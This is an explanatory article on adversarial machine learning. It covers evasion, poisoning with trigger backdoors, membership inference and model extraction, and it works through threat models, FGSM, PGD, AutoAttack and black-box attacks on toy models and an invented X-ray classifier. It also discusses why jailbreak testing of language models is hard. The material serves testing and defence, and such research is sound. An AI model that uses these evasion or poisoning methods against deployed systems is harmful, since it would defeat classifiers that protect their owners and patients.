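# Adversarial techniques in machine learning: how they attack models and how they test and improve them

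## What adversarial machine learning is

Adversarial machine learning is a branch of computer science that studies deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data. The attackers work through a system's ordinary channels: the inputs it classifies, the queries it answers and the data its developers train it on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the field by attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems, and leaves attacks on the surrounding software to conventional cybersecurity. It counts more than 11,354 references from 2021 to July 2024 on a single preprint server.

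Attacks also serve as tests. A developer who wants to know how easily a spammer could get past a filter has to try it, using the spammer's methods. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out how a spammer might reconstruct a filter from its outputs. They admitted that doing spammers' work for them may seem counterproductive, but argued that learning the weaknesses of current classifiers is the only way to fix them. That is a little too strong, since for some models one can prove a limit on the damage without running any attack. But Vassilev and colleagues point out that such proofs take a lot of computation and scale badly. For most models in use, the best evidence of security is still that competent people have attacked them and failed.

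### Models, losses and gradients

A model is a function that turns an input into an output: a photograph into the name of an animal, or an email into a probability that it is spam. Its parameters are the numbers inside the function, which training sets. Here is a model with three parameters, small enough to work through by hand:

p(x) = σ(2·x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

The input x has two features, x₁ and x₂. The parameters are the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −0.5, which give the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. The logistic function σ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, the model's probability p that x belongs to class 1. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half, so the model predicts class 1 whenever the score is positive. For x = (0.6, 0.4), the score is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 and p ≈ 0.57, so the model puts x in class 1 by a small margin.

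In practice, developers set the parameters using examples with known labels. They choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. For a model like this one, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. The loss on x is −ln 0.574, or about 0.55, if x belongs to class 1, and −ln 0.426, or about 0.85, if it belongs to class 0. They then adjust the parameters to make the average loss over the examples small, which is called training.

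The training procedure lowers the loss using a gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the loss changes as each number that could be changed increases. It computes the gradient with respect to the parameters, moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For the example above, with true class 1, that gradient is (p − 1) times the weights, or −0.426 × (2, −1) ≈ (−0.85, 0.43). The loss falls when x₁ rises and rises when x₂ rises, and it is twice as sensitive to x₁. An attacker can therefore make the model more likely to fail by lowering x₁ and raising x₂, and x₁ is the better choice if only one can be changed. Lowering x₁ by 0.1 brings p down to 0.52, while raising x₂ by 0.1 brings it down only to 0.55. A change that ignores the gradient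 may have no effect. For example, lowering x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 0.2 leaves the score at exactly 0.3.

For a linear score, the best direction is the same for every input, because the gradient of the score is the list of weights. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, give the gradient formulas for support vector machines (a family of classifiers that can draw curved boundaries) and for small neural networks. In these models the direction changes from one input to the next, so the attacker takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and steps again.

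This looks harmless with two features, but with hundreds, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose a linear classifier takes images of 784 pixels and has weights of average size 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 7.84, enough to take a probability from 0.98 to 0.02, and no one looking at the image would notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured the effect on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changes computed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, made it misclassify every digit. Random noise some sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly.

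Researchers disagree about why neural networks behave this way. Early explanations blamed the networks' nonlinearity and their overfitting to the training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that the networks are too linear, so that many tiny changes add up much as they do in the 784-pixel sum. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues the theoretical work on this question for convolutional networks, a standard type for images.

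All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which requires white-box access, meaning the attacker can see the model's parameters. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, but can still use them to estimate the gradient. For example, changing the input to the two-feature model from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.61, 0.4) raises the output from 0.5744 to 0.5793, a slope of about 0.49 in x₁, which matches the formula. This crude method needs one extra query per feature, so much of the work on black-box attacks has gone into reducing the number of queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

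The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are used in different ways. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data, and call the cases between the two "grey-box". They concede that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but defend it as the way to test a system against the worst case. A developer testing their own model has that knowledge anyway. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, warn against taking "black-box" to mean total ignorance. Someone attacking a classifier of animal photographs, for example, already knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

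### From spam filters to neural networks

The field is older than the networks that made it famous. Vassilev and colleagues trace one strand back to theoretical work of 1988, but histories usually start with spam filtering in 2004. In *Adversarial Classification*, published that year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues simulated a spammer who could add up to twenty words to each message. A standard filter missed 94 of 481 spam emails without the added words and all 481 with them. A second filter, designed to allow for the spammer's best strategy, missed 93, but it was given the exact strategy and its costs. In 2005, Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who starts out not knowing the filter. These were linear models, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 study of a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files in which the most aggressive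 evasion its designers could think of worked on 0.025% of the malicious examples. That attack, however, was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues, in a 2013 paper that they put online in 2017, followed the gradient instead and found that nonlinear detectors of malicious PDFs were easy to evade. Szegedy and colleagues arrived at much the same method, also in 2013, while trying to see what image networks had learned rather than to attack them. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected to see the background or the shape of the object change, but the changes were almost invisible. They called the altered images "adversarial examples", a name still in use. It also became common to date the whole field from their discovery, which Biggio and Roli object to at some length.

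### Four harms and their constructive uses

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and class model copying as a privacy attack. Counting copying separately is useful because it leaks the owner's property rather than a person's record. That gives four kinds of attack, and the model's owner can also make use of each one.

| Harm | NIST's term | The same procedure in the owner's hands |
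|---|---|---|
| Misleading a deployed model | Evasion | Measuring robustness |
| Exposing training data | Privacy attacks on data, such as membership inference and data reconstruction | Auditing whether a privacy guarantee holds |
| Copying the model | Model extraction | Testing how much the answers give away; proving that another model is a copy |
| Corrupting training data | Poisoning | Finding and removing harmful records |

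The list is not quite complete. For example, NIST's terminology also includes inputs that make a model waste time and energy, even if its outputs are still correct.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. Real attacks are often simpler than those studied in research. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing any gradients. Gradient-based attacks are more useful to a model's designer, however, because they come closer to the worst case. Biggio and colleagues proposed using their attack to choose between classifiers by allowing larger and larger changes to the input and recording how each classifier's performance falls. The resulting ranking can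 differ from the one on clean data, since a classifier that is more accurate on clean data may lose accuracy faster under attack.

Privacy attacks can do harm even when the model works perfectly. If the training data came from patients with a rare disease, showing that somebody's record was included reveals a diagnosis. One protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result of training. Useful models often need a loose limit, with a large value of its parameter ε (the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release), and theory alone then gives little information about how well people are actually protected. Auditors therefore test the protection by attacking the model. They plant artificial records, called canaries, in the training data and measure how visible the canaries are in the trained model's output.

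Model extraction matters most to companies that sell access to a model and keep its parameters secret. Lowd and Meek showed early on that this secrecy may offer little protection. For a linear classifier with continuous features, an attacker who sees only yes-or-no verdicts can approximate every weight as closely as desired, with a number of queries that grows at a manageable rate. Attackers often want the copy for a further purpose, because it gives them white-box access to a stand-in for the original. A model's owner can run the same procedure to find out how much an outsider could learn. If a suspiciously similar product appears, the owner can also query it and look for answers that match the original's but that an independently built model would be unlikely to give.

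Poisoning happens earlier, by tampering with the training data. The documented cases mostly involve systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it had learned from Twitter users for less than 24 hours, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift what Gmail's spam filter had learned. A poisoner has to consider how adding a given record to the training set would change the model, and the same question is useful for cleaning data. An early cleaning method, which Vassilev and colleagues attribute to Nelson and colleagues, tests each record and leaves out those that lower the model's accuracy when added.

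### The strict and the loose sense of "adversarial sample"

Some papers attribute all four harms and all four uses to adversarial examples alone. In *RX-ADS*, a paper on detecting intrusions in cars' internal networks, Wickramasinghe, Marino and colleagues (2022) define adversarial samples in the usual way, as inputs made by slightly modifying real data to fool a model. They then write that attackers can use these samples to gain information about a model and its training data, leading to privacy invasion, data corruption and model theft, among other results, and that developers can use them to remove undefined behaviour and improve generalisation. The abstract of *Wild Patterns* also extends "adversarial examples" to manipulation at training time, although Biggio and Roli carefully distinguish the attacks in the body of the paper.

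Strictly, an adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong. NIST's glossary gives a similar definition and specifies that the alteration happens at deployment. Neither definition requires the change to be small. The 2013 images became famous because their alterations were invisible, but Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimally perturbed, since a real attacker will make changes as large as the situation allows. Most privacy and model-copying attacks don't need adversarial examples. A common membership test computes the model's loss on an unaltered record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is low. The model need not make a mistake for this to work. Someone copying a model also wants the answers it actually gives, whether right or wrong. A poisoned record may be altered, but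 it affects a model that does not exist yet.

The distinction between adversarial examples and other attacks matters because protection against one attack doesn't necessarily carry over to the rest. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about a training record, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee protection against model extraction, since it protects the data and not the model. A developer who reads that adversarial samples cause privacy invasion might train a model to withstand altered inputs and assume that this also protects the patients in its training data. The definition of an adversarial example doesn't support that assumption. "Adversarial techniques" is a better name for the whole family, with "adversarial example" reserved for one member.

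What the family does share is a search, for the inputs or data that do the most damage or reveal the most. Biggio and Roli write it as one formula:

D* ∈ arg max A(D′, θ), over all D′ in Φ(D)

D is what the attacker starts with, Φ(D) is the set of changes open to them, θ is what they know about the system, and A measures how well a candidate D′ serves their purpose. For evasion, D is a single input, such as (0.6, 0.4), and the attacker searches nearby inputs for the one the model gets most wrong. For poisoning, D is a batch of training records, and searching takes much more work because a candidate's effect appears only after someone trains a model on it. Biggio and Roli apply the formula in detail to these two cases. It fits the others more loosely. Someone copying a model looks for the queries that best narrow down its parameters, and an auditor looks for the canary that would be easiest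 to detect, while the simple membership test involves almost no searching. In every case, the result means little without specifying A, θ and Φ, that is, what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

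## Setting the terms of a test

Testers write a threat model that describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. A usable threat model also limits how far an input may change (the budget, from here on) and defines failure clearly enough that two people would agree on whether the tested model passed.

In an invented example, a company sells a model that reads chest X-rays. Hospitals and clinics send images through a web interface, pay per image and get back a probability of pneumonia. The company trained the model on images of 40,000 patients. It worries that a dishonest clinic might alter X-rays of healthy people and bill insurers for treating them.

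| Entry | Threat model for the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a probability of pneumonia above 0.5 for a healthy chest |
| Knowledge | The network's design and parameters, and any defence around it, but not the training images |
| Access | Chooses the image and reads the probability, with no hand in the training data or the code |
| Budget | No pixel value changes by more than 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white |
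| Spending | 1,000 attempts per image and two weeks of one engineer's work |
| Failure | Robust accuracy below 80% on 1,000 healthy chests that the model has not seen |

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The company should settle on the 80% figure before anyone runs an attack, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one the model already meets.

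Vassilev and colleagues list six powers that can serve as a checklist for the access row: control of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs to the finished model, and the ability to query it. The clinic has only the last two. A hospital that supplies training images has other powers, so it needs its own threat model. The knowledge row should list each thing the attacker knows, because "white-box" alone is ambiguous.

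### Measuring the four harms

The usual measure for evasion is robust accuracy, reported alongside ordinary accuracy. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 920 of the 1,000 images of healthy chests when they are unaltered and 640 after the strongest attack tried. Its robust accuracy is 64%, and it fails the test. That figure is an upper limit because a better attack might lower it.

Average accuracy can hide the harm of a membership inference attack. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 patients whose images were in the training data and 10,000 whose images were not. The attack flags 300 of the first group and 10 of the second. Overall it is right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. But 300 of the 310 patients it flagged were in the data, so when it flags someone it is almost always right. Auditors therefore report the share of members caught at a very low false-alarm rate. In this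 example, the attack catches 3% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

An attacker who copies the model wants the copy to give the same answers, so testers measure how often the two agree on new images and how many queries the attacker used. Testers should also report how often the original agrees with a model trained without querying it. A copy might agree on 94% of images after 50,000 queries, but a model that a competitor trained on public X-rays might already agree on 88%. If the attacker wants a product to sell, the copy's accuracy on correctly labelled images matters more than its agreement with the original.

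How testers measure a poisoning attack depends on the attacker's goal. For general damage, they measure the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. For a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, they measure how often the trigger produces the attacker's label. They also check that ordinary accuracy has held up, since a visible drop would reveal the attack, and report how many training records the attacker had to change. They should run the same test on a model trained on clean data, because a trigger such as a bright square in the corner of an X-ray might mislead a model even without poisoning.

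### Whether to assume that the attacker knows the defence

The threat model gives the clinic the parameters and a description of the defence, which no real clinic would have. Testers assume this knowledge on purpose because secrets can get out when employees leave or documents leak, and a company cannot undo that. A test result that relies on a secret may therefore suddenly become worthless.

Defences that passed weaker tests have also failed stronger ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security (2018)* examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. Some defences made the gradient useless to standard attacks but left the adversarial examples in place, and attacks designed around each type of obstruction could still find them. An attack designed against the particular defence under test is called adaptive.

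Yet the kind of attacker assumed in these tests may hardly exist. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. The phishing pages described earlier come from the same study, and their makers used decades-old tricks. Most of the pages that had left the detector uncertain were unlike anything in its training set. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, which draws on 451,000 real phishing sites, likewise reports attackers removing logos, imitating harmless ones or attacking the software around the model.

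Part of the reason is that attackers face whole systems. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spam detector at Facebook with four layers, in which deep learning is used mostly in the last. The upper layers block attacks that need many queries, and the system does not respond immediately. A spammer may never find out what the model decided, and without that cannot estimate a gradient from its outputs. They also quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who says the main expense is building a tool that can produce varied attacks without obvious watermarks, rather than computation. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

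Apruzzese and colleagues admit that this evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that real attackers compute gradients. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and an altered image doesn't necessarily show how the attacker produced it.

Gradients may also matter less than the weakness they reveal, because they only make it faster to find. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System (2025)* points out that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best.

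The two views lead to different tests. Planning for the worst case means running adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the model. A good result also applies to every weaker attacker who stays within the same perturbation budget, but crude attackers often exceed it. A clinic that crops an X-ray, or swaps in another patient's, changes the image far more than a budget of 8/255 per pixel allows, so a model can pass the white-box test and still be vulnerable to these changes.

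Someone who plans for likely attackers starts with these simple tricks, tests the whole system and counts the attacker's hours and money. Researchers rarely count either. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found three that gave a cost in dollars and none that counted human labour. When planning for likely attackers, a defence that stops only poorly informed ones is still worth having, because they are the most common kind. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many threats have a better remedy outside machine learning or are too unlikely to justify building a robust model, though some do require one. For the X-ray company, it might be enough for insurers to have a radiologist check a sample of claims.

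*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, gives some support to both sides. The threat models of the six most studied attacks all applied to AI as companies use it, but researchers often assumed attackers had information that they would seldom have. A tester with little time should probably begin with the simple tricks, but showing that a model is robust requires the adaptive attack.

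### Why language models are harder to test

Every row of the X-ray threat model is harder to fill in for a large language model. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the field moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate before it had solved even simple ones, such as defending against small changes to images.

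Testers first have to define failure, which is difficult when a model generates text. A chest X-ray either shows a healthy chest or doesn't, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. Researchers commonly ask another language model to judge the output. These judges don't judge as well as people, can be attacked themselves, and often count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly and still miss the harmful text that the judge misses. Testers also need to check that the model is still useful, because a model that refuses every request would pass any test of harmlessness.

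Attacks on language models have no natural bound either. Limiting an attacker to small changes makes sense for images because the altered picture should still show the same thing. But a developer who wants a language model never to produce certain text wants this for every possible input, so there is no original to stay close to. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model, which would be absurd for an image classifier because the attacker could train it to be inaccurate. Automated search also works poorly on text because text changes in whole words or fragments. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than programs do, so a failed automated attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

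Membership tests need a clear distinction between records that were in the training data and records that were not. This distinction is hard to draw for language models because they are trained on huge collections full of copies and near-copies. A model may be able to summarize the plot of a Harry Potter novel from reviews and encyclopedia articles, even if the book was not in its training data. Developers seldom publish the training data, and when researchers assemble a set of "non-members" afterwards, it often differs from the training data in other ways, which can make an attack look better than it is. Retraining the model without one record would resolve the question, but a single training run can cost millions of dollars.

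Finally, companies update hosted models without announcing it and add filters around them, so a second team that repeats an experiment may be testing a different system. Testers can't restore the old version, but they can record dates and version names. They can also send the same set of queries at the start and end of a test, which may reveal a change if the answers have shifted.

Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally taken on real security. Researchers could have set artificial limits for language models too, such as allowing changes to only a few words, but mostly chose not to. Another view is that the task has become easier, because a model that must never produce certain content needn't judge the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, including as answers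 to individually harmless questions.

Others think that layers of protection, some of them secret, may reduce failures enough. Facebook's spam detector takes this approach. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems have protected users, but object that outsiders can't test them rigorously. The last view is that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true of the average attack, but see little improvement in the worst case. They recommend that a paper state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance understanding. A demonstration can be enough to expose a danger, but scientific progress needs narrow, exactly defined problems. Their advice seems right, and it would keep readers from treating one striking failure as a measurement.

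### What EU law will require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Where appropriate, their technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, and confidentiality attacks. The article doesn't set an attack budget or a passing score. It requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so the company still has to write a threat model to know what its system must withstand.

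The duty does not apply yet. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026)*, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists a draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems that was open for public comment until 15 July 2026. The standard is meant to supply criteria for deciding whether a solution is adequate.

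As a medical device, the X-ray classifier would normally fall under the 2028 date, but the duty may not apply to it at all. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to remove medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, while letting the Commission adopt specific rules for them later. The proposal is not yet law, but on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing the overlapping requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report.

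### Permission, disclosure and publication

An auditor who checks how easily the X-ray classifier can be copied may send the same 50,000 images as a competitor who wants to steal it. The audit differs from the theft in having the owner's permission and in what happens to the results. Written permission should specify the systems, accounts, dates and methods it covers, and what the auditor must do with any patient data they find.

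Instead of such a document, outside researchers usually have only the terms of service, which may forbid the queries a test requires, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided that the researchers follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from termination. The most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time, because it could then withdraw protection from researchers who embarrassed it.

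The usual practice for security flaws is to tell the owner privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. This works well when the owner can repair the flaw. For example, providers changed their interfaces after researchers showed that answers revealed part of a model. It works less well for a model that people have already downloaded, since its developer can't change those copies.

People disagree about whether to publish attacks at all. The argument against publishing is that secrecy protects people for a while and a published attack saves criminals work. If Berlin is right about attackers' costs, a finished tool helps them much more than a description of the method. The argument for publishing is that flaws may otherwise go unnoticed. Rando and colleagues cite earlier security breaches that followed when researchers could not examine systems thoroughly, and the seven defences that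 failed in 2018 might have kept their reputation if nobody had published the attacks. Releasing code also helps other researchers find mistakes, but Apruzzese and colleagues found that only half of the papers they reviewed came with code. On balance, the case for publishing methods and results is stronger, but it doesn't extend to a ready-made tool for attacking a system that people still use and its owner hasn't repaired.

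## Measuring how small changes to an input mislead a model

To measure robust accuracy, a tester attacks the same images several times, starting with the cheapest attack and ending with one designed for the model under test. An image counts as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeds on it, so the result can only fall. With invented numbers, the test of the X-ray classifier might go like this:

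| Attack | Healthy chests still classified correctly, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 920 |
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 830 |
| Ten gradient steps (PGD) | 735 |
| 100 steps from five random starting points | 690 |
| A standard set of attacks (AutoAttack) | 665 |
| An attack fitted to the model's noise filter | 640 |

If the company had stopped after one gradient step, it would have reported a robust accuracy of 83% and passed its own test.

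### Choosing the budget

The company's limit of 8/255 applies to each pixel value separately and is called an ℓ∞ limit. The main alternative, an ℓ2 limit, applies to the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Neither limit is always stricter. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image consists of 3,072 values, and testers usually allow either 8/255 per value or a length of 0.5. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, far above the ℓ2 limit, but the ℓ2 limit allows an attacker to change a single value by half its range.

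Budgets can also differ between tests on the same data. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents, allows 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, allows 4/255. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without its budget. The X-ray company could choose a budget by asking a radiologist to read images altered up to the limit. If the radiologist's diagnosis changes, the budget is too large, because the model may be right to change its answer too.

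A model that resists changes within one budget may not resist other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks that were far more robust to adversarial changes within a budget of 8/255 got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. Fog is an unfavourable case for this kind of defence, which helps on average across many types of image damage.

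### One gradient step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, changes every feature by the full budget r, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + r · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L(x, y) is the model's loss on input x with true class y, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to x, and sign replaces each component of the gradient with −1, 0 or +1.

The two-feature model, with its score of 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, puts (0.6, 0.4) in class 1 with a score of 0.3. The loss gradient there is about (−0.85, 0.43), so FGSM lowers x₁ and raises x₂, which gives the score

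2(0.6 − r) − (0.4 + r) − 0.5 = 0.3 − 3r

With r = 0.1, the input moves to (0.5, 0.5), exactly on the boundary between the classes. With r = 0.15, it moves to (0.45, 0.55), where the score is −0.15 and the probability of class 1 is 0.46, so the predicted class changes. No change within this limit can lower the score further, because both features have already moved as far as allowed in the direction that lowers it.

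FGSM shifts any linear score by r times the sum of the weights' sizes (here, 2 + 1 = 3). For an image, that sum has one term per pixel. Suppose the X-ray classifier were linear, with 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels and weights that all had size 0.0025. Changing one pixel by 8/255 would move the score by less than 0.0001. Changing all of them in the harmful direction would move it by 3.9, enough to raise the probability of pneumonia from 0.05 to 0.72. Random noise is a poor test of robustness because, if each pixel moved up or down at random instead, most of the effects would cancel and the typical shift would be only 0.018, or 224 times smaller.

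Neural networks are roughly linear only over short distances, so an attack that takes one long step can miss nearby inputs that would mislead the model. For example, suppose a model with a single feature x has the score 20(x − 0.5)² − 0.1, which is negative only between about 0.43 and 0.57. At x = 0.6 the score is 0.1 and the slope is positive, so FGSM lowers x to try to make the score negative. With a budget of 0.2, it moves x past the negative range to 0.4, where the score is 0.1 again. The attack fails even though x = 0.55, well within the budget, has a score of −0.05.

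### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues established as the standard test in a paper of 2018, recomputes the gradient after every short step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + a · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Here a is the step size. The projection Π pulls back any feature that has moved more than r from its original value or left its valid range. In the one-feature model, one step of 0.05 reaches x = 0.55. In the two-feature model, with r = 0.15 and steps of 0.06, the input moves to (0.54, 0.46) and then to (0.48, 0.52), where the score is −0.06. Another step would take it to (0.42, 0.58), a change of 0.18 per feature, so Π pulls it back to (0.45, 0.55). FGSM reached the same point in one step because the model is linear.

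PGD can fail if the tester chooses poor settings. Ten steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel by at most 5/255, so they never use the full 8/255 budget. With steps of 2/255, the attack can reach the limit after four steps and use the remaining six to refine the change. Starting several runs from random points within the budget also helps, since a run can reach a point where every small step lowers the loss. A simple check is to keep doubling the number of steps until robust accuracy stops falling.

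### A standard set of attacks

In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, which makes most of these choices automatically. It runs four attacks in turn, trying each one only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the ordinary loss and the other with a loss based on the differences between the class scores. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it lowers the model's confidence in the right answer.

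Testers need an alternative to the ordinary loss because its gradient can vanish. If a developer multiplies the two-feature model's score by 1,000, every classification stays the same, but the probability p of class 1 at (0.6, 0.4) gets so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The loss gradient, (p − 1) times the weights, is then zero, so FGSM and PGD don't move the input. The score's gradient keeps the same signs, so an attack that follows it works as well as before. AutoAttack's other loss also divides out the scale of the scores, so multiplying them by 1,000 doesn't affect it.

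In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a defended network classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly before any attack and 29 (58%) after ordinary PGD. AutoAttack's PGD with the ordinary loss reduced this to 27, and adding the other loss reduced it to 26 (52%). The network's robust accuracy on the leaderboard is 59.53%. It can be higher there, even though the full AutoAttack is stronger, because a sample of 50 images has a standard error of about seven percentage points. With the X-ray company's 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 1.5 points.

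### Attacks without access to the parameters

A black-box attacker who nudges one pixel at a time needs more than 50,000 queries to estimate a single gradient for the X-ray classifier. Random directions are cheaper. The attacker picks a direction u, gets the model's output a short distance h along it and the same distance the other way, and computes the slope:

slope = (p(x + hu) − p(x − hu)) / 2h

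The average of slope × u over many random directions u approximates the gradient. For the two-feature model at (0.6, 0.4), with h = 0.01, the slope is 0.245 in the direction (1, 1) and 0.733 in the direction (1, −1). Averaging 0.245 × (1, 1) and 0.733 × (1, −1) gives (0.489, −0.244), the true gradient of p.

For a large image, the attacker uses far fewer directions than there are pixels and accepts a rough estimate. If the weights are equal in size and the estimate gets 60% of the signs right, a fifth of the full effect remains, because the wrong 40% cancel part of what the correct 60% contribute. In the linear X-ray example, that is still about 45 times the typical effect of random noise.

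If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start with an image that already gets the desired label, such as one of a chest with pneumonia. They then change it gradually towards the image of the healthy chest, keeping only steps after which the model still outputs "pneumonia". The attack succeeds once the remaining difference between the two images is within the budget.

An attacker can also train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it with white-box access, and send those to the target. These are called transfer attacks. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes computed for one network often misled another, even one trained on different images. The substitute doesn't have to be accurate. For example, a substitute for the two-feature model might have the score 1.4x₁ − 1.3x₂ − 0.1. Its weights are far from the real ones, but their signs are right, so FGSM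 makes the same change as it would with the real weights. If the substitute had the wrong sign for x₂, the attacker would lower both features, and the real score would fall by only r instead of 3r. Flipping the answer would then take a change of more than 0.3 per feature.

### How a test can mislead

The model with the multiplied score still has adversarial examples, but the loss gradient no longer leads to them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and a developer can cause it by accident. For example, they might round every feature to one decimal place before passing it to the two-feature model, in order to remove small changes. A tiny change usually doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM and PGD again leave (0.6, 0.4) unchanged, so the defence seems perfect.

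Yet with a budget of 0.16, an attacker can reach (0.44, 0.56), which rounds to (0.4, 0.6) and gets a score of −0.3. Without rounding, the score would be −0.18, so the defence makes this attack more effective. To find the change, the attacker ignores rounding when computing the gradient but applies it when checking the answer. This works because a rounded value is close to the original.

Several patterns in the results suggest that an attack, rather than the model, is responsible for a high robust accuracy:

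| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| One step works better than many | PGD can reach any point that FGSM can | Smaller steps and a different loss |
| A black-box attack works better than a white-box one | The white-box attacker could have made the same change | Find and replace the part that masks the gradient |
| Random changes succeed where PGD fails | The gradient should lead to such changes more easily | Check whether the gradient is zero or mostly noise |
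| More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy | The attack has not finished | Run it for longer |
| Accuracy survives an unlimited budget | The attacker could have replaced the image with one from another class | Repair the attack before reporting anything |

The easiest check to run is the one with an unlimited budget. A budget of half the range from black to white is enough, because the attacker can then turn every image the same grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The X-ray company would have to include chests with pneumonia in this check, since a model that labelled every chest healthy would keep perfect accuracy on healthy ones at any budget.

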